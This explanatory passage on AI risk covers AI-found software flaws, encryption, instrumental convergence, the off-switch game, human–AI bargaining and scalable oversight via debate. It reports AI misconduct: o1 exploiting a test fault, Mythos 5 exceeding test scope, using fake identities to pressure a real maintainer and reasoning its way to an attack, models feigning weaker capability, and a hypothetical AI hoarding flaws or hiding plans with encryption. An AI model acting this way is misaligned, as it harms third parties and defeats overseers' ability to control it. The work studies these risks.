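
VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total findings had grown by nearly 12,000 since September, to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed had grown by only 15. People had become the bottleneck, as Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by October. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, also have to separate real flaws from false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

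The ledger makes the defenders' record look worse than it is because it omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). The count of fixes has also risen, but by 30 November Anthropic had still confirmed patches for only 629 of 5,087 flaws, or about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

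Attackers can be much faster. On 8 November, VulnCheck published a group of flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records system. The company set up vulnerable copies as decoys, and attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). Even a repair can help an attacker, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Google's researchers think hackers may be using AI to make these comparisons (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*).

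Keeping a flaw secret while people fix it has become less effective too. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced that from January 2027 it will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, because different models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. If a rival had a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw each day, it would have a 60% chance of finding it within 90 days and a 26% chance within 30, so the shorter deadline helps, but only if maintainers can meet it.

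So far, the extra flaws have not led to a comparable wave of attacks. Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories in October, compared with about 100 a month before June, and attackers had already exploited just one of those flaws. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the security group whose figures Hinton reports, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Defenders might then have the advantage, because they can remove a flaw permanently, while an attacker has to keep finding new ones. But companies keep writing new code, and many users are slow to install fixes.

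These figures also describe attacks by people, who mostly want money or information. A misaligned AI could save the flaws it found for a single coordinated attack, and none of them would appear in the statistics until then.

### Encryption and the 2026 refutation

Encryption is the clearest case in which a little work by the defender makes far more work for the attacker. It scrambles a message using a secret key, a string of random bits that an attacker would have to guess. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about five trillion years on average to find a 128-bit key. In AES, the most common cipher, using a 256-bit key instead takes the defender about 40% more work and makes guessing 2¹²⁸ times as hard. Greater intelligence doesn't help with pure guessing, so an attacker would have to find a flaw in the cipher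 or a better method than guessing.

In October 2026, AI systems discovered a faster method for a related problem, 3-SAT. The problem has n switches and a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three switches to be in a certain position. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every condition. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially, as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. An OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow, the computer scientist who worked with Whang on limited players, explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The running time of the new methods has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

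The result matters for encryption because the search for a key can be written as a 3-SAT problem, but the new methods don't necessarily break today's ciphers. The 3-SAT version needs switches for every intermediate step of the cipher as well as for the key, so a 128-bit key leads to a problem with many thousands of switches. Solving it could still take longer than trying every key. The theorem also describes what happens as problems become very large, and a method can be faster in that sense but slower at every size people use. Confidence in ciphers such as AES came from decades of failed attempts by experts to break them, and never depended on the hypothesis.

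The refutation does remove a reason to expect that an attacker's costs must always grow exponentially with the length of the key. The effect of losing that growth would depend on how good the resulting attack was. For a key of k bits, the defender would need the following lengths to keep the attacker's work at 2¹²⁸ steps:

| Steps in the best attack | Key length needed |
|---|---|
| 2^k | 128 bits |
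| 2^(k/log₂ k) | about 1,330 bits |
| 2^√k | 16,384 bits, or 2 kilobytes |
| k³ | about 870 gigabytes |

The second and third attacks would easily break existing 128-bit keys, and replacing them throughout the world would be a huge task. But a 2-kilobyte key is still practical, so the defender would keep a large advantage. Users of RSA, another common cipher, have already responded with longer keys to methods of breaking it that take less than exponential time, which have existed for decades. In the last row, the attacker's work grows only as a fixed power of the key's length, and the defender's advantage nearly disappears. A fast enough general method for 3-SAT would make such attacks possible, but whether one exists is part of the unsolved P versus NP problem.

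Even perfect encryption protects only the message. An attacker can steal the key from a badly written program or persuade an employee to reveal it, so security still depends on software and people. A rogue AI could also use encryption to hide its plans and its messages to other copies of itself. People trying to find out what it intended would then need trillions of years to guess the key.

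## Whether the more capable system would fight at all

A system might never use an attack, even one that nobody could stop. Some people expect an AI's aims to be too modest to bring it into conflict with humans. Others hope to build AI that lets people overrule it, and others think that even a hostile AI would rather make a deal than fight.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

LeCun and Zador wrote in 2019 that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun gave the example of orangutans, which are clever but live mostly alone and don't try to dominate one another. He concluded that a built-in drive affects behaviour much more than a reason to seek power as a means to another goal.

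Russell replied that his argument never relied on a drive to dominate. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch even without that drive, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Orangutans are weak evidence against his argument, because ruling other orangutans would get an orangutan little extra fruit, whereas power would help an AI with almost any ambitious task.

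Zador compared an attack on humanity to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is an odd solution among endless others. A robot powerful enough to kill everyone could instead put an impenetrable barrier around its off-switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is also an outcome to avoid. Zador's argument is a reason to think extermination is unlikely, but it doesn't show that people would stay in control.

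LeCun argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no reason to protect itself once the coffee arrives, and his point applies to any task that ends. But an AI that runs a power grid or manages investments always has more of its task ahead, so a shutdown would stop it from doing that work.

Philosophers still dispute how many goals give a system reason to seek power. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention work by Gallow suggesting that some traditional arguments fail if one assumes nothing about the AI's goals. They respond that the argument becomes stronger if one considers how people might treat AI. If companies constantly delete AI systems, replace them with better models and frustrate most of their goals, a tendency toward self-preservation is more likely to end in catastrophe.

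### Having a goal without maximising it

Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a system can have a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. A utility maximiser always chooses the action that scores best on a fixed measure of value, so it has a reason to control anything that might raise the score. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a system that pushes toward a goal without being a maximiser. Every real system is a pseudo-agent to some extent, because perfect maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation.

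Grace describes a spectrum that starts with an ordinary thermostat. A slightly more capable one might also open and close the windows. The system at the far end keeps the room at 68°F by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Grace thinks that useful systems could stay well short of that end. For example, a house-tidying robot might follow a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would tidy reliably but never discover that it could tidy better by taking over the street.

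Customers may prefer AI systems that are not maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. If maximisers tend to cause damage, buyers have a reason to avoid them. Grace still expects the most profitable AI to act more like a maximiser than is good for society, because some of the damage would fall on people other than the buyer.

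Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, expects the market to work against AIs that would leave others alone. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He sees an early sign of this in OpenAI's o1 model. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. It searched the test environment, found a second fault that let it start a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the secret answer. Yudkowsky argues that this persistence comes from training on difficult questions, which rewards a model for noticing errors and trying another approach.

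The o1 example counts against the idea that AI systems will only follow familiar routes to their goals. But o1 was looking for one answer in one test, which is very different from trying to build a mining empire. Grace points out that nobody has measured how strongly training and competition push systems toward maximising, or how strongly a system would have to maximise before it became dangerous.

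Grace also doubts that a small difference in goals would be disastrous. People's values already differ, so an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than having another person in charge. AI might also learn values as accurately as image generators learn faces from photographs. These generators almost never leave out the nose, which someone drawing from memory may forget. Grace acknowledges an important exception, a system that understands its training and only pretends to have the values its developers want.

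### Stopping at "good enough"

A system could also have a goal it can fully achieve. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, used the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

Whether this limits an AI depends on what has to be good enough. Suppose that an AI must make 100 paperclips, and that extra paperclips are worth nothing to it. If it tries to make success as certain as possible, there is no limit to the resources it could use after making the hundredth. Counting the paperclips might raise its confidence from 99% to 99.9%, and a second camera might raise it to 99.99%. It could then hire guards in case somebody steals one.

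An AI that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success could stop much earlier than a maximiser, since making the paperclips and counting them once would be enough. But seizing the factory would also meet the 95% threshold, and the rule includes no preference for the harmless plan. Yudkowsky adds that building a second AI that does maximise would meet the threshold too.

Difficult tasks make the problem worse. If the task is to cure a cancer, perhaps only a plan that gathers enormous resources has a 95% chance of success. Requiring only a 10% chance would allow modest plans, but the AI would then fail more often, and a competitor might offer an AI that tries harder.

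Designers could limit the time, effort and space that an AI may use. Yudkowsky thinks training is unlikely to produce such limits by itself, because an objective without them is simpler. A system might also acquire many separate objectives, and one without a limit would give it a reason to keep gathering resources. If it had 100 objectives, each with an independent 95% chance of being limited, the chance that all were limited would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The chances might not be independent, however, since one successful training method could limit every objective.

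### An AI that lets people decide

Russell's proposal that AI should be uncertain about what people want offers another way to avoid a fight. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) turns this proposal into a mathematical model. A robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to either let it continue or switch the robot off.

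Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is also worth 0 on average. If the robot waits, and the person stops only bad plans, it expects

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, because it learns from the person's choice whether the plan is good. If the person pressed the switch at random, leaving it alone would never be better than the robot's best alternative.

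In general, let U be the plan's value to the person, and let π(U) be the probability that the person allows a plan of that value. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over what the robot thinks possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the person always judges correctly. It is above zero if the robot thinks that the plan could be either good or bad.

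The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and people's mistakes can turn it into a loss. With the same stakes of +10 and −10, the robot expects the following values:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, if people are never wrong | Wait, if people are wrong 5% of the time | Wait, if people are wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
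| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 8 |

Suppose a robot's plan would do as much good if it is right as harm if it is wrong. A robot that thinks its plan is probably right should then wait for people's approval only if they are less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 90% confident, it should wait for people who are wrong 5% of the time, but not for people who are wrong 20% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off-switch.

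People may be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the chance that the person allows a plan at 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the plan's value to the person and a larger β means worse judgement. If β is 5, the person makes the wrong choice about 12% of the time when 10 units are at stake and 45% of the time when only 1 is. Later work also found that the main danger is the robot's certainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) found that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too sure of what people want and knows that they are irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people have bounded rationality, the robot will disable the off switch unless it is uncertain.

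Deference may be an unreliable way to control a very capable AI, because the AI might have less reason to defer as it learned more about people. It would become more certain of what they want, and its judgement might come to exceed theirs. People would lose little if its confidence were justified. But suppose it is 99% confident in plans that are good only 60% of the time, and that a good plan is worth 10, a bad one −10 and a blocked one 0. Acting at once would yield 2 on average, while waiting for approval from people who misjudge 5% of plans would yield 5.5.

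Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that strengthening the robot's incentive to wait reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the robot can learn about the plan's value only from the person's choice. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself.

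The model also assumes that the robot ultimately wants what is best for the person. If its objective were to make paperclips, it would learn only that production was about to stop when someone reached for the switch. The off-switch game is therefore better evidence that people could avoid creating a hostile AI than that a hostile AI would yield to them.

### How recent models behave when a task is difficult

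In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs.

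In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet.

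Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this explained the attack. They replayed the task in a simulator without internet access and added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When they asked it separately, Mythos 5 usually said after about four additions that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

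Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and the models used them only to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. They think the most likely motive was to complete the task.

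They then ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
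| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, perhaps partly because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fake. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but it mainly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same disposition might have gone further.

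The incident supports Russell's claim that a system can attack people without any drive to dominate them. It also gives some support to LeCun and Grace, since the model seems to have acted only to finish its task and not to gain lasting power. The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is worrying for built-in deference. The off-switch game assumes that a robot acts on its best judgement of what people want, but Mythos 5 often judged this correctly when asked and attacked anyway.

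### Why both sides might prefer a deal

An AI that had a reason to fight might still decide against it because it would lose too much. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight even though war destroys so much that both sides would do better to divide whatever they are fighting over. According to the summary in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, his answer is that rational countries fight mainly because they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or because they can't commit to an agreement.

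Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applied this model to people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Suppose the two sides are in dispute over 100 units of resources. If they fought, the AI would have an 80% chance of taking everything, and each side would lose 10 units in the fighting. Their expected results from war are:

- AI: 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70
- people: 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10

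Any split that gives the AI between 70 and 90 units is at least as good for both sides as war. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* explains that such a range exists whatever each side's chance of winning, as long as both sides lose something by fighting. A deal could still be bad for people, who in this example would keep at most 30 units even if they had owned all 100 before the dispute.

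### Hidden strength and sudden changes

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI knows that its chance of winning is 80%, but people think it is 40%. People expect 60 − 10 = 50 units from war, so they will concede no more than 50. The AI expects 80 − 10 = 70 units, so it won't accept less than 70, and there is no deal. With these costs, the two sides can't reach a deal whenever the AI's estimate of its chance is more than 20 percentage points higher than people's estimate.

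The AI could try to correct the mistake by telling people how strong it is, but a weaker AI would have the same reason to claim an 80% chance of winning. It could prove its strength by revealing a secret way into military computers, but people would then close it. Cappelen and colleagues also mention research in which models pretended to be less capable to avoid scrutiny. An AI that did this would lead people to overestimate their own chances.

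Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. There has never been a war between them to learn from, and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of military victory. Many people might also assume that AI could never be more than an obedient tool, and so feel certain they would win.

Even if both sides know the odds, a fast change in power can prevent a deal. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 20% this year and will be 80% next year. There are 100 units to divide each year, and the winner of a war this year would take both years' units. A war still costs each side 10. If people attack now, they expect

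0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150.

If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 units this year. Next year the AI will accept no less than 70, leaving them with at most 30. Their total is therefore at most 130, and they do better by attacking now.

Both sides would be better off if the AI could bind itself to take only 20 units each year. People would then get 160 instead of 150, and the AI would get 40 instead of the 30 it expects from war. But next year the AI would gain by breaking its promise, and people know this. The AI might also strike first, because it knows that people have a reason to attack.

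A slower change leaves room for agreement. If the AI's chance of winning a war rose only from 20% to 30%, people could count on at least 60 units next year, since they could expect that much from fighting. The AI could also let them keep all 100 this year, which would give them 160 in total and still leave 40 for the AI.

Goldstein expects AI's power to change quickly because companies keep adding data and computing power, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI can help improve AI. He gives Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a country using force to prevent a change in power. Some of what people and AI would bargain over would also change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would become weaker, and one that won the right to improve itself would become stronger, so a compromise on either could undermine the next agreement.

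*A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AI systems could make credible commitments that people can't. But the paper is about AI systems bargaining with one another, and people can't yet verify what a neural network has committed to.

A war with an AI might also be harder to limit than a war between countries. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore expect to do better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Countries build such expectations around obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. An AI might have no civilians or territory of its own, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein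 suggests creating a boundary by giving AI systems a physical state, perhaps in Antarctica.

### Legal rights for AI

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib proposed in 2024 that governments let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. They argued that AI systems with these rights could trade with people and would have something to lose from a war.

In a basic model, people and an AI each choose once whether to attack or ignore the other. In one example, each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 5, peace becomes possible because neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But peace isn't guaranteed, because each side will still attack if it expects the other to,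 since it would otherwise get 0.

The AI would need to trust human courts to uphold its rights even after a change of government. Property would also make the AI stronger, since it could spend its earnings on more computers. Legal rights could therefore shift power in a way that makes people want to attack early.

Goldstein also suggests making AI systems citizens of democratic countries or helping them build their own democracy, because democracies almost never fight one another. That record comes from human countries, whose voters have to fight and pay for wars, so it may not extend to AI.

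### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein's model is meant for rivals of roughly similar strength, and he notes that it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. Cappelen and colleagues make the same point about deterrence, which works between countries because each can seriously harm the other. Suppose a superintelligence had a 99.9% chance of winning and would lose only 0.1 units in the fighting. It would expect 99.8 of the 100 units from war, so it would reject any deal that left people more than 0.2. If people needed 1 unit to survive, it would reject every deal that kept them alive.

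Trade might seem to give people something to offer even then. Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50 without trade. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work only 25 and 45 hours.

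The law of comparative advantage assumes that both countries go on existing and keep their land. Horses could still do useful work after cars became common, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate, and many went to slaughter. Suppose that an AI gains 5 units a year from trading with people and could gain 50 a year by using their land itself. If it uses up 20 units taking the land, it makes up the loss in less than six months. Trade protects people only if the AI gains more from it than from taking what they have, after subtracting what it would lose in a fight.

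Yudkowsky argues that an AI with the resources of the whole solar system might still take Earth's. He calculates that an AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would lose about 0.000000045% of that energy by letting Earth's sunlight through. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. He could easily pay if he wanted to, and an AI that cared about people even slightly could easily spare them. Yudkowsky accepts this but doesn't think anyone knows how to make an AI care.

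People's position would be stronger if some of the AI systems were on their side. In a simple model that Cappelen and colleagues consider, each superintelligence has some chance of sharing people's goals, say 30%. If there is only one, people have a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many, and their chances are independent, about 30% of them will be on people's side. If the systems then bargain instead of fighting, people can expect to keep about 30% of the resources. Most people would prefer that to a 70% chance of losing everything.

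Cappelen and colleagues warn that the systems might fight after all, that hostile ones might easily destroy humanity even with friendly ones present, and that friendly ones might be less capable. If companies use similar training methods, each system's chance of being friendly may not be independent of the others'. People would also have to know which systems were really on their side.

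## Whether a weaker overseer can check a stronger system

To find out which AI systems are on their side, people would have to check work they could not have done themselves. Researchers call methods for doing this scalable oversight. Unlike an amateur playing Stockfish, an overseer writes the rules, and under the right rules it can check a system that would beat it at almost anything else. For example, it can choose the questions, require answers in small steps, or make two systems argue with each other.

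### Questioning a prover that may be lying

The clearest examples are interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A verifier with limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The goal is for the verifier to accept true claims and almost never accept false ones, without assuming that the prover is honest.

Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give an example that needs no mathematics. Marla says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. Arthur can't, but he can test her:

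1. While Marla's back is turned, Arthur tosses a coin to decide which of two unmarked cups gets the Coke, and pours Pepsi into the other.
2. Marla tastes both and says which is which.
3. They repeat this 50 times, and Arthur believes her only if she is right every time.

Marla passes if she can taste the difference. Otherwise she has to guess every answer, and her chance of passing is (1/2)⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. This is true whether or not Arthur can taste the difference himself.

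The same idea works for the hard problem of deciding whether two drawings of points joined by lines show the same network with its points moved. A prover can show that they do by listing which points match, but nobody knows a short written proof that always works when they don't. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a professor solves this by secretly picking one of the two networks, shuffling its points and asking his students which one he started with. He only has to shuffle and count their correct answers. If the networks differ, students with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue, and the students' chance of being right 100 times in a row is about 1 in 10³⁰.

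Both tests fail if the prover can predict or see the random choice. Randomness protects the weaker side, as it does in matching pennies. Arora and Barak prove that without randomness, questioning gives a verifier no extra power, because the prover could work out the whole conversation in advance and provide it as a written proof. Such a verifier can settle only problems in the class NP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku.

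With randomness, the verifier can do far more. Adi Shamir, building on work by Lance Fortnow and others, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that a verifier can settle by questioning a prover in this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, even if it needs an astronomically long time. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited. A prover that knew the answer could convince a verifier with an ordinary computer, and a lying prover would almost certainly fail, however intelligent it was. The theorem doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the hypothesis's refutation in October 2026 doesn't affect it.

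The guarantee covers only questions with an exact mathematical form. Nobody can write "would this plan be good for people?" in that form, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that many tasks are so subjective or loosely described that people have to judge the results. A real AI system also can't carry out the astronomically long calculations that a prover with unlimited computing power may need.

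### Two systems arguing before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate between two AI systems, judged by a human. Both systems receive the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

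In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport problem or know about the express service. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

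They also show how a debate can settle a question that would take far too long to check directly, such as how many prime numbers there are in an enormous range. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. Bob asks her to split the range in half and give a number for each half. Her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob chooses a half where she has lied, and they repeat the process:

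| Range Bob challenges | Alice's claim | True number of primes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check Alice's sums and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For a range of a billion numbers, 30 halvings would be enough.

With perfect play and enough rounds, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. A judge with the same computing time who just checks one system's answer can settle only problems in NP. Interactive proofs can also settle any problem in PSPACE, but a debate judge doesn't need randomness and has to decide only one small point at the end. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the debate's transcript.

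Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. When two debating systems took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about a pixel's colour, a protection the judge lacks in most real debates.

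### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

To win the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half contains the false number. He can count the primes if he has enough computing power, but an honest debater in a real dispute might not be able to find the lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither side can tell which one is false, even if both know that one must be. In experiments that Barnes reported in 2020, this happened without anyone planning it.

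Suppose Alice's argument has 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and Bob can't tell which one. If he has to name the false one, he has a 1% chance of being right, so Alice's lie succeeds 99% of the time.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still divides the question into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now only gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a subclaim and argue that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't reliably find a bad estimate, and Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can do this without using much more computation than Alice.

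The new rules can make an honest prover lose. A correct argument might need all 100 of its subclaims to be true. If Bob gives each a probability of 99%, and they are independent, the chance that all are true is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alice may be unable to show that 99% is too low for any one of them. An argument that still works if ten subclaims are false would avoid this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a "stable" argument, whose conclusion stays the same when the probabilities change slightly. A programmer could meet this requirement by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the argument that the program works doesn't depend on any single test.

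If every efficient argument for a true answer is unstable, the judge will reject the answer. This is safer than accepting a false answer, but people would lose some of the benefit of a more capable system. An earlier version of the work defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the mistake.

### How real judges do

The theorems assume that the debaters play well and that the judge decides the last point correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the 507 participants started with a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people chose the right answer 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. When a single copy argued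 for one answer, which might be right or wrong, accuracy hardly changed, from 51% to 49%.

Debate helped, but 57.6% accuracy is low for guarding against a dangerous system, since guessing would be right half the time. When several people read the same debate and the researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let groups of AI judges discuss their answers. In groups of the same model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In groups of different models, the opposite happened. This is another reason not to build every guard from the same model.

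Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why AI judges benefit from some debates and not others. A stronger model solved a problem and argued for its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debates, a critic built from the stronger model also told the judge whether it agreed. The last column shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers:

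| Stronger model | Judge | Problems solved alone, stronger model to judge | Change in the judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% to 29% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% to 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% to 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% to 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% to 52% | −0.2 |

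Qwen3.5-35B was much better than Qwen3-4B at solving the problems but no better at recognising wrong answers, so its criticism didn't help the judge. Criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. In those cases, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

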